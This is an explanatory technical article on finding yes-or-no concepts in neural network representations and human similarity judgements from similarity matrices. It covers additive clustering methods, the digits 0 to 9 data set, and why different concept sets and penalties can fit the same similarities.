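# Recovering discrete concepts from neural network representations by matching their similarity structure

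## From activation vectors to a matrix of similarities

An artificial neural network passes each input, such as a word or a photograph, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector that can have thousands of entries. A person can learn almost nothing from reading such a vector directly, so researchers have looked for simpler components that explain it. One family of methods assumes that these components are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word is plural or whether a photograph shows an animal. These methods find the properties from a table of how similar the inputs' vectors are to one another. Psychologists took the same approach to people's similarity judgements in the 1970s, long before anyone tried it on networks.

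An *item* is one of the inputs under study. Its *representation* is the vector of activations the network assigns to it. A *concept* is a yes-or-no property of items, whether or not people have a name for it.

### Representations as sums of concept directions

The idea that concepts in neural networks combine by addition owes much to word embeddings, vectors that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it in text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known regularity in these vectors, which is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". It looks as if adding one fixed vector turns male words into female ones.

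The regularity is real, but whether addition is a good description depends on the network, the layer and the items. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also lists properties with a different geometry, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

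Where it is a good description, the model is short. Each concept has a *concept direction*, a vector in activation space, and an item's representation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that the item has. Put the representations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the concept directions as the columns of a matrix W. Record who has what in the *concept matrix* S, with one row per item, one column per concept, and a 1 where the item has the concept and a 0 where it does not. Then

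X = W Sᵀ

where the raised T means that rows and columns of S change places. Alleman and Fusi (2024), in *Unsupervised Learning of Categorical Structure*, pose the search for concepts in this form, as splitting the data into a continuous part and a binary part.

Four words and two concepts are enough to see how it works. This is S:

| | royal | female |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 0 |
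| woman | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the directions for "royal" and "female" are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. The squared length of a direction is its *concept weight*, so the weights are 4 and 1. In a layer of two neurons, the directions could be (2, 0) and (0, 1). Man is then at (0, 0), king at (2, 0), woman at (0, 1) and queen at (2, 1), and these points form the corners of a rectangle.

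The plain model assumes that each concept has one fixed strength and that representations contain no noise. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) relaxes both assumptions by letting an attribute contribute more strongly to one object than to another and by including some noise in each representation. If a network represents queens as more royal than duchesses, for example, the plain model fits it only approximately.

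### The kernel

The inner product of two vectors is a common measure of their similarity: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The matrix of inner products between all pairs of items is the *kernel*, K = XᵀX. Substituting the model gives

K = (W Sᵀ)ᵀ (W Sᵀ) = S (WᵀW) Sᵀ

The small matrix in the middle, WᵀW, has one row and one column per concept. Its diagonal holds the concept weights, and its other entries are the inner products between different concept directions. The similarity of two items is the sum of the entries of WᵀW for all pairs of a concept from the first item and a concept from the second.

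If the concept directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another, all entries off the diagonal are zero. Writing w for the list of weights and s₁, s₂ and so on for the columns of S, the kernel becomes

K = S diag(w) Sᵀ = w₁ s₁s₁ᵀ + w₂ s₂s₂ᵀ + …

Each product s₁s₁ᵀ is a table with a 1 for every pair of items that both have the concept and a 0 for every other pair. Similarity is then the total weight of the concepts that two items share. Without orthogonality this simple form is lost, because terms that mix two concepts remain. (They can cancel only when the columns of S are linearly dependent.)

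For the four words, K is:

| | man | king | woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| king | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| woman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| queen | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros for man are an accident of where the origin lies. In a real network the representations usually have some vector in common, and it adds to the entries of K without separating any item from any other. Distances are free of this problem. The squared distance between two items is the similarity of the first to itself, plus that of the second to itself, minus twice their similarity to each other. With orthogonal directions this comes to the total weight of the concepts on which the two items differ:

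| | man | king | woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| king | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| queen | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

King to woman and man to queen are both 5, since each pair differs in royalty and in sex.

*Centring* makes the kernel depend only on distances. It subtracts the mean representation from every item. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) use an equivalent method, multiplying K on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where n is the number of items, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the mean and scaling all vectors to the same length consistently brought different models' similarity matrices closer together, which suggests that the mean reflects the particular model more than the items.

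This step can be done from squared distances alone, without the activations. *Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry* (2015) gives the derivation. If the mean is at the origin, the average squared distance from one item to all items equals that item's squared length plus the average squared length. Averaging again over all items gives twice the average squared length. These two results give each item's squared length, and the squared lengths and distances together give the inner products. In the example, every word's average squared distance to the four words (itself included) is 2.5, so the average squared length is 1.25, and each word's squared length is also 1.25. Man and queen are at squared distance 5, so their centred similarity is (1.25 + 1.25 − 5)/2 = −1.25.

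Centring raises the similarity of man and woman from 0 to 0.75, because two items then also count as similar when both lack a concept. Replacing "female" with "male" would not change the centred kernel, so the kernel can determine only the *split*, the division of the items into two groups. This is the mildest case of a more general problem, that several concept matrices can give the same kernel.

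### When the directions are not orthogonal

If the two directions keep their lengths but meet at an angle of 60 degrees, their inner product rises from 0 to 1. King and woman then have a similarity of 1, even though they share no concept. Queen's similarity to itself rises from 5 to 7, to king from 4 to 5, and to woman from 1 to 2.

The rectangle has become a slanted parallelogram. Its sides still have squared lengths of 4 and 1, but the squared distance is now 3 between king and woman and 7 between man and queen. The analogy still holds exactly, because king minus man plus woman equals queen in any parallelogram. Success on analogy questions is therefore not evidence that concept directions are orthogonal.

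The difference shows up in the squared distances. When concepts are orthogonal, the squared distance between two items is the sum of the weights of the concepts on which they differ, so it can never exceed the sum of their squared distances to a third item. Here the squared distance from man to queen is 7, but those from man to king and from king to queen are 4 and 1, which add up to only 5. No set of orthogonal yes-or-no concepts, however large, could produce these numbers. A method that assumes orthogonality can only approximate such a kernel, possibly with concepts other than those in W.

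It is not clear how often the assumption holds in real networks. Some work on brains and networks treats it as a desirable property. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, a 2026 paper on networks that learn several tasks at once, cites a definition of an "abstract" representation as one that encodes each underlying variable linearly, along approximately orthogonal directions. For language models, Lee and colleagues describe findings that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions under a suitably chosen inner product. They add that later work weakened this evidence, because even random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

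Nearly orthogonal directions would still help, whatever the cause, but small overlaps add up. Two items with 20 concepts each give 400 pairings between their concepts, nearly all of which involve two different concepts. Bangachev and colleagues show that, for representations of length 1, the resulting error is at most proportional to the number of concepts per item times the largest overlap between two directions. The simple form of the kernel is therefore safest when each item has few concepts. Bangachev and colleagues also extracted candidate directions from 30 models and found smaller overlaps in the models with more dimensions.

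### Why work with similarities at all

The first reason is that rotating the whole activation space changes every neuron's activations but no distance or inner product. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, give the one-line proof: for a rotation Q, (QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX, since QᵀQ is the identity. They also use a standard calculation to recover a recognisable map of five Swiss cities from a table of train times between them. Only the map's orientation and scale have to come from elsewhere. But the kernel contains no information about single neurons, so a concept carried by one neuron and a concept carried by a thousand neurons together can have the same effect on the kernel.

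Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore rotations but not arbitrary stretching. They prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish representations whose rank equals the number of items. A representation can have this rank whenever the layer has at least as many neurons as there are items. Stretching also changes the lengths of concept directions, so concept weights would lose their meaning if the measure ignored it.

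The kernel's size also depends only on the number of items. The neurons of a 500-neuron network and a 5,000-neuron network can't be paired one to one, but both networks give a 100-by-100 table for the same 100 items. Kornblith and colleagues compared such tables after centring and could identify corresponding layers in networks with different widths and different random starting points. They mostly used inner products, the only case to which the formula S(WᵀW)Sᵀ applies, but a kernel that falls off exponentially with squared distance gave similar results in most of their experiments. Neuroscientists were already using this idea. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes using matrices of distances to compare brains with computational models, with behaviour and with the brains of other species.

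A similarity matrix can also be built from human judgments, without activation vectors. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses data from people who saw three items and picked the odd one out. If a pair appeared m times and people picked the third item c times, the pair's similarity is (c + 1)/(m + 2). Six picks out of eight appearances give a similarity of 0.7. The resulting matrix may not equal the inner products of any set of vectors, in which case the concept model can fit it only approximately.

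A drawback of the similarity table is its size. Mahner and colleagues use a set of 1,854 photographs, which gives about 1.7 million pairs, and twice as many photographs would give about four times as many pairs. A computer can compare them all, but human participants cannot judge every pair, so tables built from human judgements tend to have gaps.

The kernel also yields S and the weights but not W, because rotating the activations changes the concept directions without changing the kernel. Finding those directions therefore requires the activations themselves. A common method, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies to concepts such as "valid", is to subtract the average representation of items without the concept from the average of those with it. With all four words, the average of king and queen minus the average of man and woman is (2, 0),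 the correct direction for "royal". Without queen, the result is (2, −0.5), because the only royal word left is male, so the difference includes part of the "female" direction with its sign reversed. Fitting all the directions at once by least squares avoids this error if the concept matrix is correct.

### Concepts, clusters and principal components

Ordinary clustering puts each item in only one group. Two clusters of the four words, such as {man, woman} and {king, queen}, would capture royalty but not sex. Four clusters would separate all the words but wouldn't show that king differs from queen as man differs from woman. Concepts can overlap, so queen can belong to both the royal and female groups. Meeds, Ghahramani and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Dyadic Data with Binary Latent Factors*, gave this as the reason for using binary features instead of cluster labels. Clusters are the special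 case in which every row of S contains a single 1. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, a 2022 paper on how brains might separate such factors, treats this case as a fundamentally different problem, because an item that belongs to one category can't belong to the others.

Principal component analysis, the standard way to simplify a set of vectors, finds the direction along which the items vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each item gets a real-valued coordinate on each axis. For the original four words, the method happens to recover the concepts. The first axis is "royal", with coordinates of −1 and 1, and the second is "female", with −0.5 and 0.5.

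This success depends on the concept directions being orthogonal and having unequal weights. In the version with the 60-degree angle, the concept directions are not at right angles, but the principal axes must be. Measured from man, the four words then have coordinates of about 0, 0.6, 2.0 and 2.6 on the first axis, which don't suggest a yes-or-no property. If the directions are orthogonal but the weights are equal, the words form a square, which varies equally in every direction, so principal component analysis may return any pair of perpendicular axes. If it returns the diagonals, man and queen lie at opposite ends of one axis, with king and woman together in the middle. Mahner and colleagues also complain that, in practice, such axes are often hard to interpret beyond the first few.

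In the square example, requiring concepts to be binary singles out the directions for "royal" and "female", because they are the only two directions in the plane along which the four words take just two values.

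## Additive clustering of human similarity judgements, 1979 to 2008

In the 1970s, psychologists had two main ways to analyse a table of judged similarities. Multidimensional scaling placed the items as points in a space, which worked well for colours. Hierarchical clustering sorted them into groups, but any two groups had to be either separate or one inside the other. Tenenbaum's *Learning the structure of similarity* gives countries as an example of where this fails. Some are communist, some African and some French-speaking, and there is no reason to expect these groups to be separate or nested.

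Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie dropped the restriction in their additive clustering model (ADCLUS), in which each cluster is a concept. They presented the model at a conference in 1973 and published a full account in 1979.

### The model

The similarity of two items is the total weight of the concepts they share, plus a constant. Arabie and Carroll (1980), in *MAPCLUS*, write the table of predicted similarities as

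P W Pᵀ + C

P is the concept matrix, which the previous section called S. W is a diagonal matrix of concept weights, and C has the same constant c in every entry off the diagonal. Apart from the constant, this is the kernel for orthogonal concept directions, although Shepard and Arabie had no activation vectors. They required the weights to be non-negative because they saw no way to interpret a negative one. The model includes the constant because a rating scale has no natural zero. Adding it has the same effect as adding a concept that every item has.

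The model leaves out the diagonal of the table, which holds each item's similarity to itself, so a concept that only one item has does not affect the similarities being fitted. The table is also not centred, so lacking the same concept does not make two items more similar in the model, and a concept and its negation give different predictions. Ruml points out in *Constructing Distributed Representations Using Additive Clustering* that including both a concept and its negation would make shared absence count towards similarity.

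The usual measure of fit is the *variance accounted for*. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the similarities from their mean. Predicting the mean for every pair scores 0%, and a perfect fit scores 100%.

### Fitting it

If the concepts are known, finding the weights is a simple least-squares problem. Finding the concepts is much harder, because even five items allow more than a billion sets of concepts.

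Shepard and Arabie's program used each similarity value in turn as a threshold. It listed every group whose members were all at least that similar to one another and which no other item could join. It then shortened the list while trying to keep the fit high. Arabie and Carroll report that the list could exceed the computer's memory with as few as 30 items, and that the program often failed to produce a usable solution.

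Their replacement, MAPCLUS, lets the entries of the concept matrix take any real value at first and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. The user sets the number of concepts in advance. The program fits one concept at a time while holding the others fixed, which is called alternating least squares. For each concept, it subtracts the other concepts' predictions from the observed similarities and fits the concept to what remains. It finds the concept's weight by regression and adjusts the concept's entries in small steps that reduce a loss function.

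The loss is αA + βB. A is the squared error, scaled by the variance of what remains to be explained. B is a penalty, and its numerator adds up the following term over pairs of items, where pᵢ is item i's entry for the concept:

[(pᵢpⱼ − 1) pᵢpⱼ]²

The term is zero if the product pᵢpⱼ is 0 or 1, and 0.0625 if the product is 0.5. Arabie and Carroll note that without B the problem would reduce to principal component analysis, so only the penalty makes the answer discrete. The program starts with α and β equal, raises β until the entries are almost binary, and then rounds them. After fitting each concept, it re-estimates all the weights together. Finally, it tries changing one or two of a concept's memberships at a time and keeps any change that improves the fit without making a weight negative.

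Tenenbaum's 1996 algorithm treats the memberships as unknown binary variables. It assumes that each observed similarity is the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise, so every possible concept matrix has a probability for given weights. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first averages the squared error over all concept matrices in proportion to their probability. The second finds the weights that minimise this average, which is again a least-squares problem.

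The first step can't be done exactly, because ten items and eight concepts already allow 2⁸⁰ matrices, or about 10²⁴. Tenenbaum approximates it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one membership at a time given all the others. The sampling starts with an assumed noise level that is far too high, so that very different matrices all have a chance of being drawn, and lowers it step by step. This makes the algorithm less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. Tenenbaum tested it on ten artificial data sets with 12 items and eight concepts. When set to find eight concepts, it recovered all of them on the first run for every data set. When set to find 12, it typically gave only the eight correct ones a weight clearly above zero.

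The psychologist Lee (2002), in *A Simple Method for Generating Additive Clustering Models with Limited Complexity*, keeps a probability for each entry of the concept matrix, starting at 0.5. Each round draws 50 matrices from these probabilities, fits weights to each, and moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the best matrix. This first stage uses as many concepts as there are items and saves the 100 concepts with the largest weights found during the search. A second stage searches in the same way for the best selection from those 100, scoring each selection on its fit and its number of concepts.

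Ruml objected to fitting one concept at a time because this fixes the order in which memberships change and leaves some weights out of date. Ruml's algorithm can change any single entry in the membership matrix, using a gradient to choose the most promising one, and it refits all the weights after each change. When no change improves the fit, it makes the least harmful one, locks that entry and tries to improve the fit again. As more entries are locked, the search has to move away from the old solution. The algorithm stops if it has changed every entry without finding a better solution.

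### The digits 0 to 9

Researchers have tried all these methods on the same data. In 1975, Shepard and two colleagues asked people how similar the digits 0 to 9 were as abstract concepts. The resulting table gives one similarity value for each of the 45 pairs of digits, pooled over people and over three ways of presenting the numbers: verbally, as written numerals and as dots.

Shepard and Arabie's best published solution had ten concepts and accounted for 83.1% of the variance. Three of the ten were {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which led Tenenbaum to suspect that fewer concepts would do. The best of five runs of Tenenbaum's algorithm accounted for 90.9% with eight. Lee's method found the same eight, as well as a solution with a ninth:

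| Digits | Tenenbaum's interpretation | Weight among 8 | Weight among 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 4 8 | powers of two | 0.444 | 0.353 |
| 0 1 2 | small numbers | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| 3 6 9 | multiples of three | 0.331 | 0.326 |
| 6 7 8 9 | large numbers | 0.291 | 0.249 |
| 2 3 4 5 6 | middle numbers | 0.255 | 0.241 |
| 1 3 5 7 9 | odd numbers | 0.216 | 0.239 |
| 1 2 3 4 | smallish numbers | 0.214 | 0.232 |
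| 4 5 6 7 8 | largish numbers | 0.172 | 0.183 |
| 2 4 6 7 8 | (none) | – | 0.105 |
| Constant | | 0.148 | 0.129 |
| Variance accounted for | | 90.9% | 92.8% |

In the eight-concept solution, 3 and 9 are both multiples of three and both odd, so their predicted similarity is 0.331 + 0.216 + 0.148 = 0.695. The digits 8 and 9 share only "large numbers" and get 0.439. The digits 3 and 8 share no concept, so they get only the constant, 0.148. Separate or nested groups could not produce this pattern, because 9 shares some concepts with 3 but not 8, and another with 8 but not 3.

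The ninth concept is almost the even numbers, but it includes 7 and leaves out 0. Adding it cuts the weight of "powers of two" by a fifth, because 2, 4 and 8 also belong to the new concept. A concept's weight therefore depends on which other concepts are in the solution.

Ruml gave the algorithms equal running time by letting the faster ones restart until the slowest had finished one run. With eight concepts for the digits, Ruml's search explained an average of 91% of the variance and a later version of MAPCLUS explained 90%. A simplified version of Lee's search averaged 87%, but Ruml had limited it to 10,000 candidate solutions. MAPCLUS could run 157 times in the time Tenenbaum's algorithm took to run once. In that comparison, MAPCLUS averaged 91% and Tenenbaum's algorithm 90%.

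These differences are small, and the ranking depends on the data. On confusions between capital letters, MAPCLUS averaged 82% and Ruml's search 76%. *Assigning Features using Additive Clustering* (Ruml, 2001) suggests that much of MAPCLUS's success comes from its last phase, which tries changing one or two memberships at a time. Ruml also found that the older algorithms ranked quite differently on randomly generated data than on human data. Success on artificial data, such as Tenenbaum's algorithm had, is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on real judgements.

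### Choosing the number of concepts

Fit alone can't determine how many concepts to use, because a model with enough concepts can reproduce any similarity table exactly. Shepard and Arabie's rule of thumb was to explain at least 80% of the variance with at most about as many weights as items. Arabie and Carroll let the user choose the number of concepts, and Tenenbaum and Ruml also fixed it before each run.

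Lee instead used the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard statistical score that balances fit against the number of parameters:

BIC = E/s² + m log(n(n − 1)/2)

E is the sum of squared errors, m the number of concepts, n the number of items and s an estimate of the noise in the data. The best solution is the one with the lowest score. For the digits, the logarithm of 45 is about 3.8, so an extra concept must reduce E by more than 3.8s², which means that more precise data justify more concepts. The required reduction is 0.038 if s is 0.1, but less than 0.01 if s is 0.05.

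Normally s is estimated from how much people's ratings disagree, but Lee did not have the individual ratings for the digits and so tried 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on an assumption about noise. Lee argues that earlier authors implicitly made the same assumption whenever they fixed the number of concepts.

Apart from the noise estimate, this criterion penalises only the number of concepts. It doesn't depend on which items have them, and it doesn't count the memberships as parameters, although each extra concept for the digits adds ten binary entries. Lee accepted these limits to keep the calculation simple. In *Regarding the complexity of additive clustering models*, Navarro (2003) describes complexity under a measure Lee had proposed a year earlier as depending on the size and overlap of the clusters as well as their number, but urges some caution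 in interpreting that measure.

Navarro and Lee (2001), in *Clustering Using the Contrast Model*, give a formula of this kind, the Geometric Complexity Criterion:

GCC = E/(2s²) + ((m + 1)/2) ln(n(n − 1)/(4πs²)) + ½ ln det G

The last term contains a penalty that depends on the concepts' size and overlap. When only shared concepts count towards similarity, each diagonal entry of G is the number of pairs of items inside one concept, and each other entry is the number of pairs that two concepts share. Leaving the constant aside, the concepts {0, 1, 2} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} contain 3 and 10 pairs and share none, so the determinant is 3 × 10 = 30. If {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} replaces the second concept, the two share three pairs, and the determinant falls to 30 − 9 = 21. The overlapping concepts get a smaller penalty because changing one weight has partly the same effect as changing the other, so the model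 can produce fewer distinguishable tables.

Navarro and Lee needed such a measure because they also let differences between items reduce similarity. Their model ranges from using only shared concepts, as in additive clustering, to using only differences, as with the squared distances in the previous section. They found that models based on shared concepts fit difference-based data better than models based on differences fit data based on shared concepts, so comparing fits alone would favour shared concepts. For English kinship terms, the criterion was lowest for a model with nine concepts that used both shared concepts and differences.

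### Probabilities for concepts

Navarro and Griffiths (2007), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Features From Similarity Judgments*, calculate how probable each concept is given the data, because a single best solution does not show how close the alternatives were. They present the approach in a longer journal article, *Latent Features in Similarity Judgments* (2008).

The method starts from the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over concept matrices that sets no upper limit on the number of concepts. The process builds the matrix one item at a time. If nₖ of the earlier items have concept k, the nth item gets it with probability nₖ/n. The item also gets a random number of new concepts, on average α/n, where the researcher chooses α. Together with a distribution over weights and the assumption of Gaussian noise, this gives every combination of concepts and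 weights a probability, and the program samples combinations according to these probabilities.

For the digits, the most probable number of concepts was 11, but it had only 27.2% of the probability. Most samples (92.6%) had between 9 and 13. These were the ten most probable concepts:

| Digits | Among Tenenbaum's eight? | Probability | Average weight when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 6 9 | yes | 0.79 | 0.326 |
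| 2 4 8 | yes | 0.70 | 0.385 |
| 0 1 2 | yes | 0.69 | 0.266 |
| 2 3 4 5 6 | yes | 0.59 | 0.240 |
| 6 7 8 9 | yes | 0.57 | 0.262 |
| 0 1 2 3 4 | no | 0.42 | 0.173 |
| 2 4 6 8 | no | 0.41 | 0.387 |
| 1 3 5 7 9 | yes | 0.40 | 0.223 |
| 4 5 6 7 8 | yes | 0.34 | 0.181 |
| 7 8 9 | no | 0.26 | 0.293 |

The table includes seven of Tenenbaum's eight concepts, but two of them, "odd numbers" and "largish numbers", have probabilities below 0.5. Instead of the eighth, {1, 2, 3, 4}, the table has {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, one of the near-duplicates in Shepard and Arabie's solution. The probabilities depend on the noise level, which Navarro and Griffiths fixed at 0.05 for these data.

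The data for the 26 capital letters were less ambiguous, with each of the ten most probable concepts having a probability of at least 0.92. The number of items also matters. In simulations with eight items and six true concepts, the most probable number of concepts was only three, but with 32 items and ten true concepts it was ten.

### What the clusters were evidence of

Shepard and Arabie wrote of "discrete psychological properties of objects", and Navarro and Griffiths wanted to find the mental representations behind people's inferences. Tenenbaum was willing to read the clusters as psychologically natural classes once the membership probabilities were all close to 0 or 1. Ruml had the more practical aim of producing binary codes for objects, for use in models of cognition, without writing them by hand.

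The digits show a problem with the psychological reading. Five of Tenenbaum's eight concepts are runs of consecutive numbers, which Tenenbaum takes together to represent magnitude. Magnitude is a matter of degree, and a model limited to yes-or-no properties has to approximate it with overlapping runs like these. "Smallish numbers" is therefore poor evidence that people have a yes-or-no concept of smallishness. "Powers of two" and "multiples of three" are better evidence of yes-or-no concepts because they are not runs.

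Pooling the judgements hides differences between people. If everyone gave "odd numbers" a weight of 0.216, the average table would be the same as if half gave it 0.432 and the other half ignored it. Arabie and Carroll were already working on an extension, INDCLUS, that gave each person a separate set of weights.

Researchers' expectations also affected which solutions they published. Arabie and Carroll analysed how often listeners confused 16 English consonants heard through noise. They published an eight-concept solution that accounted for 89.6% of the variance because other eight-concept solutions, which reached 90.7%, were harder to interpret. The published clusters therefore make sense partly because the researchers selected solutions they could interpret.

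Arabie and Carroll found no eight-concept solution that grouped the nasal consonants m and n, which phonologists regard as an obvious class. They suspected that the class was less clear in the data than phonologists might insist, but MAPCLUS more likely missed the best solution. Tenenbaum's eight-concept solution included the class and accounted for 90.2% of the variance, and the later searches by Lee and Ruml included it and reached 91.8%.

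Better search does not help when very different solutions fit almost equally well. For the same data and number of concepts, Arabie and Carroll occasionally found solutions that each accounted for over 90% of the variance but had few concepts in common. Some differed in fit by as little as 0.4 percentage points. They had added the last phase of MAPCLUS partly to eliminate this problem, and when it persisted they began to suspect that the model itself caused it.

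## Why different concepts can produce the same similarities, and how a penalty chooses

Quite different sets of concepts can fit a table of similarities exactly, even when the table contains no noise and the search is perfect, so Arabie and Carroll were right to suspect the additive model itself. A method that returns a single answer has to choose among these sets, usually by looking for the one with the smallest penalty, a quantity such as the number of concepts.

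### Differences that don't matter

The order of the concepts is arbitrary, and on a centred kernel, replacing a concept with its negation, such as "female" with "male", also makes no difference. If only the first of four items has a concept, the concept's centred column is (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4). The negation's column has the opposite signs, which cancel when entries are multiplied to form the kernel. Three concepts can be put in six orders, and there are eight ways to choose which of them to negate, so the same solution can be written in 48 ways.

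Centring removes any concept that every item has, and two identical concepts have the same effect as one with their combined weight. Below, two solutions count as different only if they use different splits of the items or give the same splits different weights.

### Four items at equal distances

Suppose four items, a, b, c and d, are all at squared distance 1 from one another, so their representations form a regular tetrahedron. One explanation is that each item has a concept of its own, with weight 1/2. Any two items then differ on two concepts, so their squared distance is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

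Three concepts that each divide the items two against two, again with weight 1/2, work just as well:

| | {a, b} | {a, c} | {a, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items a and b differ on the last two concepts, and b and c differ on the first two. Every pair differs on exactly two of the three concepts, so every squared distance is again 1. These balanced splits place the items at alternate corners of a cube.

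The centred kernels also agree. With single-item concepts, a's own concept adds 1/2 × (3/4)² = 9/32 to its similarity to itself, and the other three add 1/32 each, for a total of 3/8. For the similarity of a and b, their own concepts add −3/32 each and the other two add 1/32 each, for a total of −1/8. With the balanced splits, every centred entry is 1/2 or −1/2, so each concept adds 1/8 to the similarity of two items if they are on the same side and −1/8 if they are on opposite sides. An item's similarity to itself is therefore 3/8. Two different items are on the same side in one split and on opposite sides in the other two, so their similarity is 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 = −1/8.

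Any mixture of the single-item concepts and the balanced splits also fits. If each single-item concept has weight t/2 and each balanced split has weight (1 − t)/2, for any t between 0 and 1, every squared distance is t + (1 − t) = 1. Four items can be split in only seven ways, and these mixtures are the only non-negative weightings of those splits that give the right distances.

The two explanations mean very different things, but we cannot tell from the distances which one is right. Single-item concepts would suit four words with nothing in common. Balanced splits would suit man, king, woman and queen, if a network gave equal weight to "royal", "female" and a third concept, {man, queen}, which groups the word that is both royal and female with the word that is neither.

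### What each penalty chooses

| | Single-item concepts | Balanced splits | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total weight | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Memberships (ones in S) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Penalizing the number of concepts or the total weight selects the balanced splits, while penalizing memberships selects the single-item concepts. "Sparsity" is therefore ambiguous. The balanced splits have fewer concepts, but the single-item solution has fewer items per concept and fewer concepts per item.

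No solution can have fewer than three concepts, because each concept adds at most one dimension and a tetrahedron has three. A penalty on total weight favours balanced splits, regardless of what the concepts mean, because they need less weight to produce the same distances. The six squared distances add up to 6. Each unit of weight on a balanced split adds 4 to that sum, because the split separates four of the six pairs, whereas a unit on a single-item concept adds only 3.

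The gap in total weight between balanced splits and single-item concepts widens with more items. Seven balanced splits of weight 1/4 can explain eight equidistant items with a total weight of 1.75, while eight single-item concepts have a total weight of 4. Deza and Laurent (1994), in *l1-Rigid Graphs*, show that balanced splits give equidistant items the smallest possible total weight, which is always below 2. For 100 items, the single-item concepts have a total weight of 50.

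Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about concepts. Penalizing the number of concepts makes sense if a network reuses a few concepts across many items. If most concepts are rare, it makes sense to penalize the number of memberships instead. The complexity criteria for additive clustering rest on such assumptions, as do the penalties in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few active units.

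Even when the penalties agree, the answer can be wrong. If the four words have the concepts "royal" with weight 4 and "female" with weight 1, and each word also has its own concept with weight 1, then only three concepts are needed to produce the same distances: "royal" with weight 5, "female" with weight 2 and {man, queen} with weight 1. For example, the squared distance between man and king is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 with the original concepts and 5 + 1 = 6 with the alternative.

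| | Original concepts | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 6 | 3 |
| Total weight | 9 | 8 |
| Memberships | 8 | 6 |

All three penalties prefer the alternative, although {man, queen} played no part in producing the distances.

A method that made this mistake would make it on every run. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish between getting the same representation each time, up to a simple transformation, and getting one that matches the hidden factors behind the data. A penalty can ensure the first, but the second also depends on assumptions about how the data were generated.

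Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, state such an assumption explicitly. They limit the number of links between classes and concepts, as one might limit memberships. They prove that, if the data vary enough, comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each from the rest. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". The comparison separates "shell" from "ocean" but not "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Recovering every concept that varies between classes requires a more diverse set of classes.

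### One concept for every pair

Additive clustering, which ignores the diagonal of the similarity table, can also fit perfectly with meaningless concepts. One way is to give each pair of items a concept that only those two items have, with a weight equal to their similarity. No other concept contains both items, so the model reproduces every similarity off the diagonal, provided none is negative. For the digits 0 to 9, this takes 45 concepts, which only restate the table.

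The trick usually fails if the diagonal of the similarity matrix must match too. An item's similarity to itself must be at least the total weight of its concepts, which here is the sum of its similarities to all other items. If 100 items have representations of length 1 and every pair has a similarity of 0.1, that sum is 9.9, but each item's similarity to itself is 1.

Matching distances adds another constraint, because a concept for one pair also separates those two items from all the others. *On $\ell_1$ embeddings of finite metric spaces, and sphere-of-influence graphs* (Jabuka and Mirbagheri, 2025) studies the distances that weighted splits of this kind can produce. They cannot produce some very simple distances. Suppose that four of five items have identical representations and the fifth is at squared distance 1 from them. One single-item concept explains this exactly, but every split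 that separates a pair from the rest would put some distance between identical items.

Where the pairwise fit does work, the penalties treat it differently. If three items all have a similarity of 3 to one another, one concept that they all share, with weight 3, replaces three pair concepts and is better on every count. The choice is less clear if the similarities are 3 for a and b, 4 for a and c, and 5 for b and c:

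| | Pair concepts only | With a shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and weights | {a, b} 3, {a, c} 4, {b, c} 5 | {a, b, c} 3, {a, c} 1, {b, c} 2 |
| Number of concepts | 3 | 3 |
| Total weight | 12 | 6 |
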